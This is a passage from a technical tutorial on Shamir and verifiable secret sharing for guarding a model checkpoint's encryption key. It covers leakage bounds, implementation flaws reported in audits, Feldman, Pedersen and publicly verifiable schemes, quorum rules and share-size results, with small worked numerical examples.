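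Arithmetic modulo a large prime offers more protection because results wrap around. Modulo 11, for example, 3 + 10 gives 2, so an odd and an even number add up to an even one. Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin proved in 2018 that Shamir's scheme over prime fields resists any one-bit leakage from each share if the threshold is at least 0.907n. The leaked bits then have almost the same distribution for any two secrets, whichever one-bit function of each share the attacker chooses. They conjectured that the same holds when the threshold is any fixed fraction of n.

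Later proofs lowered the bound to 0.668n. In October 2026 Nguyen lowered it to just below half, (1/2 − 10^−14)n, and Sun and Wootters independently proved a similar result. A month later, *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (Zhang, Wang and Kong, 2026) lowered it to 0.489n. The conjecture cannot extend to thresholds that shrink relative to n, because one-bit attacks exist when the threshold is around n/log n. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack by Boudgoust and Simkin that recovers the secret in any scheme with linear recovery when about log₂ t bits, plus a constant, leak from each share.

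None of these proofs covers five custodians, because they all require a sufficiently large n. Small groups are more exposed. For additive sharing over a prime field, Venkitesh describes an attack that uses the lowest bit of each share to tell two secrets apart, with an advantage of (2/π)^n over guessing. That is about 26% for three shares and 10% for five. The attack only tells two chosen secrets apart, which is much easier than finding an unknown 256-bit key.

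A small leak matters more if the attacker also has complete shares. In the example modulo 11, custodians 1 and 2 can narrow the secret to 0, 3, 5, 7 or 9 if they learn that custodian 3's share is odd.

### Errors in programs

A program can also break perfect secrecy by departing slightly from Shamir's method. The most direct error is to number the custodians from 0 instead of 1, because the first custodian then receives the share at x = 0, which is the key itself.

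The check that x isn't zero must use the field's arithmetic. Modulo 11, custodian number 11 is the same as 0 and receives the share 7, which is the secret itself. Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) reported this mistake in six projects, including the cryptocurrency company Binance's library for threshold signatures, which several parties produce jointly. Participants supplied their own numbers, so a malicious participant could submit the modulus as their number and steal other users' secret keys. Trail of Bits found the flaw in October 2021, and all but one of the projects had fixed it by December 20.

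The same programs also failed to check whether two participants' numbers were equal modulo the group's size. Modulo 11, custodians 1 and 12 would receive the same share. Recovering the key from both shares requires dividing by 12 − 1, which is zero modulo 11, so the affected programs crashed. Even without the crash, the two custodians would contribute only one useful share between them.

Ordinary integer arithmetic can let two custodians work out a secret that should require three, as the earlier example showed.

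Poor randomness is harder to notice because recovery still works. A thief who learns the coefficients 5 and 3 can compute the secret from custodian 2's share alone, as 7 − 5 × 2 − 3 × 4 = −15, which is 7 modulo 11. If the dealer program generates its coefficients from a 32-bit seed, any custodian can try all of the roughly four billion seeds and test each resulting key on the checkpoint.

Reusing coefficients is just as serious. If the program shares all 32 bytes of the key with the same coefficients, each custodian can XOR any two bytes of their share and get the XOR of the corresponding two bytes of the key. A guess for one byte then determines all the others, so only 256 keys remain to try. *Audit-Report Privy.io Shamir Secret Sharing 02.2023* (Heiderich and Conde, 2023), from the security firm Cure53, confirmed that a library from the wallet company Privy chose new coefficients for every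 byte.

The same audit introduced a different error by recommending that the highest coefficient never be zero. Heiderich and Conde noticed that a zero would place the shares of a 3-of-5 split on a straight line, and they rated this possibility a serious flaw. But two custodians cannot tell when the coefficient is zero, and excluding zero creates the bias described earlier, which lets custodians 1 and 2 of the example rule out the secret 1.

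Another firm raised this objection in July 2023, and Cure53 reversed its advice in April 2024. MacPherson (2025) recounts in *Allowing zero leading coefficients in our open-source SSS library* that Privy removed the rule in January 2025. He says the rule never exposed Privy's own system to a practical attack.

The leak from one split is tiny, but it adds up if a dealer splits the same key repeatedly and an attacker gets one share fewer than the threshold each time. RustSec's *Bias of Polynomial Coefficients in Secret Sharing* (2024) reports a similar error in the Rust library sharks, which drew coefficients from 1 to 255 instead of 0 to 255. Cure53 estimated that 500 to 1,500 splits could be enough to recover a secret under ideal conditions, such as a threshold of two.

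Before version 2.0.0, the Rust library shamir always used a threshold of three, whatever the user had chosen, according to Wiz's *GHSA-978j-88f3-p5j3*. A test with a 3-of-5 split would have passed, even though any three people with shares could have opened a 5-of-9 split. Tests should therefore cover several thresholds and confirm that recovery fails with one share too few.

A program can also implement the mathematics correctly and still leak shares while it runs. Heiderich and Conde warned that Privy's library looked up products in tables at positions that depended on the shares, so an attacker on the same machine might infer the shares from the processor's cache. HashiCorp's key-management program Vault had a similar weakness. In March 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29780* (2025) described timing leaks in a Python library for verifiable secret sharing, which lets holders check their shares against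 public values. A companion entry from GCVE (2025) reported that the library's protection against deliberately induced hardware faults was inadequate. The library ran a calculation several times and compared the results, but Python could not keep the runs truly separate.

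## Verifiable secret sharing

Most of the checks so far catch a custodian who alters a share, but they assume that the dealer split the key honestly. A dishonest dealer or a software fault can produce inconsistent shares, such as 4, 7, 5, 10 and 6 modulo 11. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 then recover 7, while custodians 3, 4 and 5 recover 2. The ten possible groups of three recover nine different numbers. No polynomial of degree at most 2 passes through even four of the five points, so a Reed–Solomon decoder cannot correct the shares. Signatures don't help either, because the dealer can sign false shares.

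Verifiable secret sharing (VSS) lets custodians check their shares on arrival. Chor, Goldwasser, Micali and Awerbuch introduced the idea in 1985. Decentralized Thoughts (2022), a research blog, lists three requirements:

- Validity: if the dealer is honest, recovery returns the dealer's secret, even if corrupt custodians send false shares.
- Hiding: if the dealer is honest, the corrupt custodians learn nothing about the secret before recovery starts.
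- Binding: once the dealing is over, the honest custodians' shares fix a single value, and recovery can return only that value, even if the dealer is dishonest.

### Feldman's scheme

In the earliest schemes, the custodians had to question the dealer to check their shares. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, removed that exchange. The dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial, meaning a value that fixes the number without openly stating it:

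1. Everyone agrees on a group in which discrete logarithms are hard. The example again uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11.
2. The dealer splits the secret 7 with Shamir's polynomial, f(x) = 7 + 5x + 3x².
3. The dealer publishes 2 raised to each coefficient: 2⁷ = 13, 2⁵ = 9 and 2³ = 8.
4. The dealer privately sends each custodian i the share f(i).
5. Custodian i checks that 2 raised to the share equals 13 × 9^i × 8^(i²) modulo 23.

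Custodian 2 holds the share 7, and 2⁷ is 13 modulo 23. The commitments give 13 × 9² × 8⁴, which reduces to 13 × 12 × 2 = 312, also 13 modulo 23. The two results agree because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the product of the commitments is 2^(7 + 5×2 + 3×4), or 2^f(2).

If custodian 4 receives 10 instead of 9, their share gives 2¹⁰ = 12, but the commitments give 6. If custodian 5 receives 6 instead of 8, their share gives 18, but the commitments give 3. The same check exposes a false share during recovery, so the custodians can discard it and use any three shares that pass.

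The check is reliable only if every custodian has the same list of commitments. Otherwise, a dealer could send custodians 4 and 5 a second list that matches their false shares. To prevent this, Chen and Lindell, in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, have the participants send one another the lists they received and stop if any two differ. Custodians should also count the commitments. If the dealer publishes four, the polynomial has degree 3, and recovery now takes four custodians even though every share passes the check.

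Feldman's first commitment, which is public, is 2 raised to the secret. If the secret is a random private key in a group of realistic size, an attacker has to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find it. But an attacker can find a six-digit PIN by computing a million powers and checking which one matches. Feldman avoided this by sharing a random exponent and hiding the real secret in the exponent bits that are hardest to compute from the published power. Many later descriptions skip this step and use the secret itself as the exponent. Chen and Lindell call the published value "a feature and not a bug" when the secret is an elliptic-curve private key, because the value is the matching public key.

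An AES-256 data key has no public counterpart, so publishing a generator raised to that key, as Feldman's scheme does, gives an attacker a new way to recover it. On a 256-bit elliptic curve, the best published general method finds the exponent in about 2^128 steps, compared with 2^256 for trying every key, and a large quantum computer would need far fewer. Feldman's scheme therefore suits a private wrapping key much better than a data key.

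### Pedersen's scheme

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, masked each commitment with a second random number. The commitment to a number s with mask r is g^s × h^r, where the bases g and h are chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h.

In this example, g = 2 and h = 3, still modulo 23. Alongside f, the dealer draws a second polynomial, 4 + x + 6x², and uses its coefficients as masks. The commitments are 2⁷ × 3⁴ = 18, 2⁵ × 3¹ = 4 and 2³ × 3⁶ = 13. Each custodian receives one value from each polynomial, and custodian 2 receives 7 and 8. Custodian 2 computes 2⁷ × 3⁸ = 9 and compares it with 18 × 4² × 13⁴, which is also 9.

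The number 18 does not reveal the secret, because 2² × 3⁶ is also 18. Each secret from 0 to 10 fits 18 with exactly one mask, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any mask. Pedersen proved that two custodians learn nothing about the secret even if they pool everything they have and have unlimited computing power.

That freedom lets a dealer cheat only if the dealer knows the logarithm of h to base g. Anyone who can open 18 both as 7 with mask 4 and as 2 with mask 6 can compute this logarithm as (7 − 2)/(6 − 4) = 5/2, which is 8 modulo 11, and 2⁸ is indeed 3. Cheating is therefore at least as hard as finding the logarithm. The dealer must not choose h alone, since a dealer who picks it as a known power of g can cheat. Pedersen leaves the choice to a trusted party or a joint coin-flipping protocol.

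Feldman's commitments fit only one polynomial, so even a dealer with unlimited computing power cannot hand out inconsistent shares that pass verification, but the scheme's secrecy depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. Pedersen's scheme has perfect secrecy but relies on the same assumption to ensure that shares are consistent.

No verifiable secret sharing scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can offer both guarantees unconditionally. Pedersen argued that if even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not produce inconsistent shares, every share that passes custodian 3's check would lead to the same secret. Custodians 1 and 2, if they also had unlimited computing power, could then search for any such share and combine it with their own to recover the secret.

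Pedersen's scheme is usually the better choice for a checkpoint that must stay secret for years, because its commitments still reveal nothing if someone breaks the discrete logarithm after the dealing. After such a break, a custodian could submit a false share that passes the check, which might block recovery but would not by itself expose the weights to an outsider. The drawbacks are that each custodian stores 64 bytes instead of 32 and the commitments no longer reveal the public key.

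### When dealer and custodian accuse each other

A custodian whose check fails has only a private message as evidence. The others cannot tell whether the dealer sent a false share or the custodian is lying. Baghery (2023), in *Π*, gives a rule that lets them proceed without settling the question:

1. The custodian broadcasts a complaint.
2. The dealer must publish the disputed share, and everyone checks it against the public data.
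3. If the share passes, the custodian adopts it and the protocol continues. If it fails, or if the dealer stays silent, everyone disqualifies the dealer.
4. More than two complaints from the five custodians also disqualify the dealer. The scheme assumes at most two corrupt custodians, so at least one of three complaints must be honest.

A false complaint reveals only a share that the attacker already has. A genuine complaint against a dishonest dealer also sacrifices little secrecy, because that dealer already knows the whole key. But if the complaint results from a transmission error between two honest parties, publishing the share means an outsider needs only two of the other four shares. In that case, a developer who is not in a hurry would do better to split the key again with fresh coefficients.

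Signed shares resolve some disputes between senders and recipients. In a protocol that Pedersen describes, a participant who receives a bad share publishes it with the sender's signature, which proves the sender's fault. Signatures do not resolve disputes in which a participant claims to have received no share.

Chen and Lindell drop the complaint round, and any participant whose check fails stops. Their version stays secure even when most participants are corrupt, as long as the number of corrupt participants is below the threshold, but a single corrupt participant can block the split. That risk seems acceptable for five known custodians, since the developer can investigate and start again.

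### Checking without a hardness assumption

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson published a scheme in 1988 whose secrecy and consistency both hold against unlimited computing power. Pedersen's impossibility result does not apply to it because the custodians communicate with each other, which requires private channels and a broadcast channel that delivers the same message to everyone.

The dealer hides the secret in a polynomial with two variables. For four custodians, any two of whom can recover the secret, the polynomial could be p(x, y) = 7 + 5x + 2y + 4xy modulo 11. Custodian i receives p(i, y) and p(x, i). Custodian 1 gets 1 + 6y and 9 + 9x, and custodian 2 gets 6 + 10y and 2x. Both can now compute p(1, 2) = 2 and p(2, 1) = 5, so they exchange these values and compare them. Their ordinary Shamir shares are p(0, 1) = 9 and p(0, 2) = 0, which lie on the line 7 + 2y.

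If the honest custodians' polynomials agree at every point where they should match, all their shares come from one polynomial of the right degree. When two custodians disagree, they broadcast the values they expected, and the dealer publishes both polynomials of any custodian whose values are wrong. The others accept only if the published polynomials are consistent with their own. The split is valid if at least three of the four custodians accept without having had their polynomials published.

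The comparison reveals nothing about the secret. Custodian 1's two polynomials contain three independent numbers, and the dealer drew three random coefficients, so every possible secret is equally consistent with what custodian 1 sees.

According to Decentralized Thoughts, recovery relies on Reed–Solomon decoding, so fewer than a third of the custodians can be corrupt. A 3-of-5 split therefore cannot withstand two corrupt custodians with this method. Pedersen cites a 1989 scheme by Rabin and Ben-Or that tolerates any corrupt minority, with a tiny chance of error. These protocols usually assume that messages arrive on time, but *A Survey on Perfectly-Secure Verifiable Secret-Sharing* (Chandramouli, Choudhury and Patra, 2021) also covers networks where they may not.

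### Shares that anyone can check

With Feldman's or Pedersen's scheme, a custodian can check only their own share. Stadler (1996) pointed out in *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing* that they therefore cannot tell whether the other custodians received valid shares. In publicly verifiable secret sharing (PVSS), the dealer encrypts each share under its holder's public key and publishes the ciphertext with a proof that it contains a valid share. An auditor or regulator can then verify every share without holding one.

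Schoenmakers (1999), in *A Simple Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing Scheme*, keeps Feldman's commitments and adds a second base, here 3. Suppose custodian 2 has the private key 4 and so the public key 3⁴ = 12. The dealer encrypts the share 7 as 12⁷ = 16. Anyone can compute 2⁷ = 13 from the commitments, so the dealer only has to prove that the exponent that turns 2 into 13 also turns 12 into 16:

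1. The dealer draws a random number, say 3, and publishes 2³ = 8 and 12³ = 3.
2. A hash of the public values supplies a challenge, say 5.
3. The dealer publishes the response 3 − 5 × 7 = −32, which is 1 modulo 11.
4. Anyone can check that 2¹ × 13⁵ = 8 and 12¹ × 16⁵ = 3.

The random number masks the share in the response. A dealer who used two different exponents could pass the check only if the challenge happened to be favorable, and the chance of that is negligible in a group of realistic size.

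Because everyone can run this check, Schoenmakers' scheme needs neither private channels nor a complaint round. Chen and Lindell use a similar method for backup holders who are offline during the split, such as a custodian whose share goes straight into a vault. Participants who are online can confirm that the absent holder's share is valid.

Custodian 2 decrypts 16 to 3⁷ = 2, not to the share 7, and three custodians together recover 3 raised to the secret. The dealer must therefore derive an encryption key from that value instead of sharing an existing key. For model weights, a larger drawback is that all five encrypted shares are public. Anyone who records them can recover the secret without any custodian's help if computing the discrete logarithms becomes feasible.

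### Hash-based and lattice-based versions

Baghery's framework replaces powers with any sound commitment method, including an ordinary hash function. The dealer again draws a second random polynomial r(x), for example 4 + x + 6x², and publishes a hash of each pair f(i), r(i). The dealer then hashes all five hashes together to get a challenge d, and publishes the polynomial z(x) = r(x) + d × f(x).

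If d is 3, z(x) is 3 + 5x + 4x² modulo 11. Custodian 2 knows f(2) = 7 and computes z(2) − 3 × 7 = 7 − 21 = −14, or 8 modulo 11, which should be r(2). The share passes if the pair 7 and 8 hashes to the published value. The dealer must fix the hashes before learning d. If the five shares don't lie on one polynomial of degree at most 2, at most one value of d allows a z(x) that passes all five checks.

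The scheme needs an honest majority, and its secrecy depends on the hash function. As with Feldman's scheme, a guessable secret needs extra protection. Two dishonest custodians could guess it, work out the other shares and test them against the hashes. Baghery prevents this by adding a further random value to each hash. A random 256-bit data key doesn't need this protection, so this method fits a data key better than Feldman's.

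Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues outlined a family of such schemes in *PiVer* (January 2026), for NIST's call for threshold cryptography. On a laptop, with 256 share holders, the hash-based version took the dealer 0.83 milliseconds, compared with 0.34 for plain Shamir sharing and 2.17 for their alternative to Feldman's scheme. Each holder's check took about two microseconds. Five custodians clearly have no need to skip verification to save time. However, PiVer is only a preview, and by November NIST (2026) had not confirmed the deadlines for full submissions.

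Hashes alone don't provide public verifiability. Minh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a publicly verifiable secret sharing (PVSS) scheme in *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing*, using lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions that several post-quantum systems rely on. They describe it as the first post-quantum PVSS scheme whose security proof does not treat a hash function as perfectly random.

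### Whether the shared key opens the weights

A dealer who passes every check can still keep a copy of the key, and removing this risk requires all the custodians to act as dealers at once. The dealer can also share a number unrelated to the checkpoint. The checks guarantee only that every group that meets the threshold recovers the same secret, which, as Pedersen observed, "could be whatever the dealer claims".

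Feldman's scheme partly closes this gap when the secret is a private wrapping key. The custodians compare the first commitment, 13, with the public key that the training cluster uses. If the two match, any three custodians can decrypt whatever the cluster encrypts under that key. PiVer includes a variant in which the dealer also publishes a commitment to the secret. Young and Yung address the general problem of publicly proving that a shared value has a specific property, such as matching a given public key.

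A matching public key doesn't show that the wrapped data key stored with the file is the one that encrypted it, and a symmetric data key has no public key to compare. The most direct remedy is a test decryption, in which three custodians recover the key on an isolated machine, decrypt all 2 TB and compare the result's hash with one the training team recorded before encryption. Testing one chunk is not enough, because the dealer could have encrypted the others under a different key.

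If all five shares have passed verification, one successful test covers all ten groups of three. Without verification, the custodians would need three tests, with custodians 1 and 2 joining each of the others in turn. They should also record a hash of the encrypted file so they can later confirm that a stored copy matches the one they tested.

The supervised test decryption puts the whole key on one machine. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that by letting the dealer prove, without revealing the key, that the committed number, used as an AES key, correctly encrypts a known part of the file, such as its header. But the proof would cover only that part, and the full checkpoint contains 125 billion AES blocks, so the test decryption is more practical for a file of this size.

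## Quorum rules beyond any t of n

In a 3-of-5 split, all custodians are interchangeable, so three people from the same department can decrypt the checkpoint. A developer may prefer a rule that depends on who takes part, such as requiring agreement from two of three security officers and two of four executives.

An access structure is the list of groups that may recover the secret. It must be monotone, meaning that if a group may recover the secret, so may every larger group that contains it. No scheme can avoid this, because the larger group can ignore the extra shares. Secret sharing therefore cannot enforce a rule such as "any three custodians, unless the auditor objects". The closest substitute is to require the auditor's share, so that the auditor can block recovery by withholding it.

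### Two officers and two executives

A plain threshold cannot express the rule about officers and executives. Two officers and two executives are enough, so the threshold would have to be four or lower. But 17 of the 35 possible groups of four break the rule, including the group of all four executives. A threshold of six would exclude every forbidden group, but decryption would then be impossible whenever any two people were absent.

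The dealer can build the rule from methods already described. With the key 7 and arithmetic modulo 11:

1. The dealer splits 7 additively into two random-looking parts, 3 and 4.
2. The dealer shares the 3 among the officers with the line 3 + 2x, which gives them 5, 7 and 9.
3. The dealer shares the 4 among the executives with the line 4 + 6x, which gives them 10, 5, 0 and 6.

Officers 1 and 3 have the Lagrange coefficients 3/2 and −1/2, which are 7 and 5 modulo 11. They compute 7 × 5 + 5 × 9 = 80, which is 3 modulo 11. Executives 2 and 4 have the coefficients 2 and −1, and they compute 2 × 5 − 6 = 4. The two parts add up to 7.

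Three officers and one executive know that one part is 3, but the other part could still be any number from 0 to 10, so they learn nothing about the key. Each person stores a single number as long as the key. The scheme assumes seven different people. If the head of security is also an executive and holds a share in each group, three people can satisfy the rule.

Some cryptocurrency owners already use this construction through SLIP-39, a format that writes each share as a list of ordinary words. Rusnak, Vejpustek and colleagues (2017), in *Shamir's Secret-Sharing for Mnemonic Codes*, proposed an early version so that one program could recombine shares made by another. The current format has two levels, with one threshold for the number of groups and another inside each group. With the *Reference implementation of SLIP-0039*, the rule about officers and executives takes one command:

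`shamir create custom --group-threshold 2 --group 2 3 --group 2 4`

Every share records its group, its number within the group and the thresholds, so a thief who reads one share learns how many more are needed. Spark's *Shamir's Secret Sharing for Bitcoin* lists four bits for each of these fields, which allows up to 16 groups of 16 members. A share of a 256-bit key takes 33 words.

The 2017 draft stored a 32-bit hash of the secret in the polynomial's highest coefficient, so that holders could tell whether recovery had worked. This gives up perfect secrecy, because holders who are one share short can test each candidate key against the hash. About 2^224 candidates for a 256-bit key would remain, which is still far too many to try.

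### Any rule as a formula

Ito, Saito and Nishizeki proved in 1987 that every monotone rule has a perfectly secret scheme. Their method generalises Shamir's padlocks. The dealer splits the key into parts that add up to it, with one part for each forbidden group that any extra member would turn into a quorum. Everyone outside a group receives that group's part. The rule about officers and executives has seven such groups, which consist of either one officer with all four executives or all three officers with one executive. Each officer therefore stores two numbers and each executive three.

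A formula often gives shorter shares. Leichter and Benaloh (1988), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, start from the correspondence between sharing rules and monotone functions, which people can write with AND and OR. The dealer works through the formula from the outside in:

- At an AND, the dealer splits the value additively, with one part for each branch.
- At an OR, the dealer passes the whole value to every branch.
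- At a custodian's name, the dealer gives that custodian the value.

Their example has four custodians, of whom either the first two or the last two may recover the secret. For the secret 7, the dealer could give 2 and 5 to custodians 1 and 2, and 10 and 8 to custodians 3 and 4. Each pair of numbers adds up to 7 modulo 11. The dealer must draw fresh random numbers for each pair of custodians, because if custodians 3 and 4 also received 2 and 5, custodians 1 and 4 could recover the secret together.

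Each custodian stores one number for every appearance of their name in the formula. A 3-of-5 threshold written as a choice between ten groups of three uses each name six times. Even the shortest AND/OR formulas for thresholds grow in proportion to n log n, as Tassa (2007) notes in *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*. It is better to treat a threshold as a third operation alongside AND and OR, and use Shamir's scheme for it. The formula "two of the officers AND two of the executives" then names each custodian once.

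### Rules as matrices

All these constructions are special cases of the monotone span program, a model of computation that *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* credits to Karchmer and Wigderson. It consists of a matrix whose rows each belong to a custodian. The dealer puts the secret and some random numbers into a vector and multiplies each row by it to get a share. For the four-person rule, the vector is (7, 2, 10):

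| Custodian | Row | Share, modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 0) | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 10 |
| 4 | (1, 0, −1) | 7 − 10 = 8 |

A group can recover the secret exactly when some combination of its rows equals (1, 0, 0). The rows of custodians 1 and 2 add up to that vector, so their shares add up to the secret. No combination of the rows of custodians 1 and 4 equals it. Adding (1, 0, 1) to the dealer's vector changes the secret to 8 but leaves both their shares the same. Repeating the step produces every other possible secret, so all eleven are equally consistent with their shares. The same argument proves perfect secrecy for any forbidden group in any span program.

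In Shamir's 3-of-5 scheme, custodian i has the row (1, i, i²), and the Lagrange coefficients are the multipliers that combine three rows into (1, 0, 0). Other quorum rules may give one custodian several rows. According to *Secret Sharing on Superconcentrator* (2023), Beimel proved that span programs and linear secret sharing schemes are equivalent. Custodians under any rule of this kind can therefore add shared secrets, replace their shares or use their multipliers as exponents in threshold decryption.

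Feldman's check also works here. The dealer publishes 2⁷ = 13, 2² = 4 and 2¹⁰ = 12 modulo 23. Custodian 4 computes 2⁸ = 3 and compares it with 13 ÷ 12, which is also 3. *On Computational VSS for General Access Structures* (Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues, 2025) points out that most computational schemes for verifying shares under general rules also depend on discrete logarithms, which limits the protection they offer against quantum computers.

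### Several shares for one person

Shamir suggested giving more shares to more important people. Suppose the chief security officer holds two of six shares, four custodians hold one each, and the threshold is three. The officer and any one custodian can then meet the threshold, but without the officer it takes three custodians.

A thief who robs the officer also needs only one more share. If each person again has a 5% chance of theft and a separate 5% chance of loss, the thief's chance of getting the key rises from 0.12% to 0.97%, about eight times as high as with five equal custodians. The chance of losing the key falls to 0.07%. Raising the threshold to four reverses this, with a 0.07% chance of theft and a 0.97% chance of loss. The officer could keep the two shares in different places, but this helps only if no single theft can reach both.

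Giving each person a weight and requiring a minimum total cannot reproduce the rule about officers and executives. The rule allows officers 1 and 2 with executives 1 and 2, and it also allows officers 1 and 3 with executives 3 and 4. If executive 2 and officer 3 switch groups, the result is all three officers with executive 1, and officer 1 with executives 2, 3 and 4, both of which the rule forbids. The switch doesn't change the combined weight of the two groups, but that weight would have to be at least twice the threshold before the switch and less than twice the threshold after it.

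### Senior and junior custodians

Suppose custodians 1 and 2 are senior, and recovering the key requires three of the five custodians, including at least one senior. The dealer can split the key additively into two parts, share the first among all five with a threshold of three, and give each senior a copy of the second. Each senior then stores two numbers, and each junior stores one.

Tassa found a way to give each custodian just one share. Seniors receive values of Shamir's polynomial, while juniors receive values of its derivative. The derivative of f(x) = 7 + 5x + 3x² is f′(x) = 5 + 6x, which does not contain the secret, 7. Custodians 1 and 2 still hold 4 and 7, but custodians 3, 4 and 5 now hold 1, 7 and 2. Any two juniors can work out the coefficients 5 and 3, but all three together learn nothing about the secret. If custodian 1 joins two of them, they subtract both coefficients from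 4 and get −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

The numbers assigned to custodians affect who can recover the secret. If a sixth custodian joined as a junior with the number 6, their share would be f′(6) = 41, which is 8 modulo 11. Custodian 1 could subtract that from their own share, 4, and get the secret with only two people present. If the junior had the number 7 instead, custodians 1, 2 and 7 could not recover the secret at all. Tassa proved that numbering seniors before juniors avoids both problems if the prime is large enough. For five custodians and a threshold of three, his bound allows any prime above 250.

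The method also fails in the 256-element field that many programs use for bytes. The derivative of x² is 2x, which is zero in that field, so all the juniors would receive the same number. *A Hierarchical Secret Sharing Scheme over Finite Fields of Characteristic 2* (Shima and Doi, 2017) adapts the method to such fields. For a 256-bit key, though, the additive construction avoids all these problems and requires each senior to store only 32 extra bytes.

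Requiring a senior's share does little to prevent theft. At the same 5% risks, it lowers the chance of theft only from 0.12% to 0.10%, and it raises the chance of losing the key to 0.33%, mainly because the key can no longer be recovered if both seniors' shares are lost. The better reason to adopt the rule is to stop juniors from acting without a senior.

Simmons studied a more permissive hierarchy, in which two vice presidents of a bank, three senior tellers, or one vice president and two tellers can authorise a transfer. In his geometric scheme, the vice presidents' shares are points on a line, and the tellers' shares are points on a plane that contains this line. The line and the plane both meet a public line at the same point, which is the secret. Two vice presidents can reconstruct the line, and three tellers, or one vice president and two tellers, can reconstruct the plane.

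The dealer must choose the points carefully, and checking them can take exponential time. *Asymptotically ideal Disjunctive Hierarchical Secret Sharing Scheme with an Explicit Construction* (Ding et al., 2026) presents a scheme that avoids exponential work for the dealer and keeps shares small, but it offers only computational security and needs many public values. For one short key, the dealer can simply share it twice, once among the vice presidents with a threshold of two and once among everyone with a threshold of three.

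In both kinds of hierarchy, a senior can take a junior's place. The rule about officers and executives instead divides people into compartments that must all take part, so a third officer cannot stand in for a missing executive. Tassa and Dyn's *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation* also covers compartments with upper bounds, where only a limited number of people from each count towards the total.

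### How long the shares can get

The rules that organisations write down usually have short formulas, but an arbitrary list of allowed groups may not. For over 30 years, as Applebaum, Beimel and colleagues (2019) recount in *Secret-Sharing Schemes for General and Uniform Access Structures*, the best general method needed shares of about 2^n bits for a one-bit secret and n holders. Liu and Vaikuntanathan broke that barrier in 2018. The table gives the best known exponent c at each date, where shares take about 2^(cn) bits:

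| Date | Any scheme | Linear schemes |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| 2019 | 0.892 | 0.942 |
| 2020 | 0.637 | 0.762 |
| 2021 | 0.585 | 0.758 |
| 2025 | 0.585 | 0.756 |
| August 2026 | 0.496 | 0.5 |
| September 2026 | 0.494 | 0.5 |

The August figures come from Nir (2026), in *Resolving the Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing*, and the final improvement from the revised version, *Resolving the Worst-Case Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing*. Nir found some of the constructions and proofs in conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The linear scheme is surprisingly simple:

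1. The dealer divides the holders into a left and a right half.
2. For every possible group T on the right, including the empty one, the dealer draws a random pad and gives it to everyone on the right who is not in T.
3. For every group U on the left, the dealer adds to the key the pads of all groups T that would form a forbidden group with U.
4. The dealer splits this masked key additively among the members of U. Everyone on the right gets the version for the empty U.

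A forbidden group whose right-hand members are T lacks the pad for T, and that pad masks every version of the key the group can assemble. An allowed group has all the pads it needs. If it lacked one, all its right-hand members would belong to the corresponding T, so the allowed group would lie inside a forbidden one, which monotonicity rules out.

Each holder stores at most 2^(⌈n/2⌉−1) + 1 numbers, where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Five custodians therefore need at most five numbers each, or 160 bytes for a 256-bit key, whatever the rule. Forty holders might need 17 MB each, and a hundred about 18 petabytes. Almost all rules require shares of size roughly 2^(n/2) in every linear scheme, so linear schemes cannot do much better in general. *Rank Measures and Exponential Lower Bounds for Multilinear Secret Sharing* (Khazaei, 2026) constructs specific rules that need exponentially long shares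 even when the dealer shares many secrets at once and the share length is averaged over them.

The proven minimum for schemes of any kind is far lower. In the 1990s, Csirmaz constructed rules that require shares about n/log n times as long as the secret. His slides *Secret Sharing Schemes* (2008) list improving this bound by a factor of log n as an open problem. Williamson made that improvement in *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling* (2026), constructing the main argument with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol.

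Williamson's rule has two teams and a set of coordinators, all of equal size. Each coordinator pairs the members of the two teams differently. A group may recover the secret if it contains a coordinator and at least one person from each of that coordinator's pairs. Under this rule, some holder must store at least n/6 + 1/2 times the length of the secret. With 99 holders, this lower bound is 17 times the secret's length, while the upper bound from Nir's linear scheme is about 560 trillion times. The proof of the lower bound uses only Shannon's basic inequalities for entropy, which cannot yield a bound that grows faster than n, so raising it much further will take other methods.

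Shares can be much shorter if computational security is enough. *Succinct Computational Secret Sharing for Monotone Circuits* (Lu, Nassar and Waters, 2025) presents a scheme in which share size does not depend on the number of operations in the quorum rule. The scheme uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for hiding how a program works.

### Custodians who count as one

Shared accounts and shared administrators weaken any access structure, including a plain threshold. If a quorum requires two officers and two executives, an administrator who can reset all four of their accounts controls a complete quorum.

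The developer can test for this by listing every person, account, provider and backup system that can reach any shares. Each entry's shares must form a forbidden group. If the developer also wants protection against two of these parties colluding, the combined shares of every pair must form a forbidden group too. For joint computations in which some participants send false data, *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* also requires that no two of the sets an attacker might control together include everyone. For example, five custodians spread over only two cloud accounts fail that condition.

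In a milder case that is easier to overlook, only custodians 1 and 2 share an account, and a single 5% chance of theft covers both their shares. A thief who gets into the account needs just one more share, so the chance that a thief obtains the key is 0.73%, six times the figure for independent custodians. The dealer could give custodians 1 and 2 identical copies of one share, so that a thief gains only one share from the account. That reduces the risk of theft to 0.05%. But only four different shares then exist, and if one failure can also destroy both copies, the chance that the key can't be recovered rises from 0.73% to 1.4%. Keeping five different shares and moving custodian 2's to a separate account with a different administrator restores the original 0.12% for both risks.

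## Sharing the weight file or sharing its key

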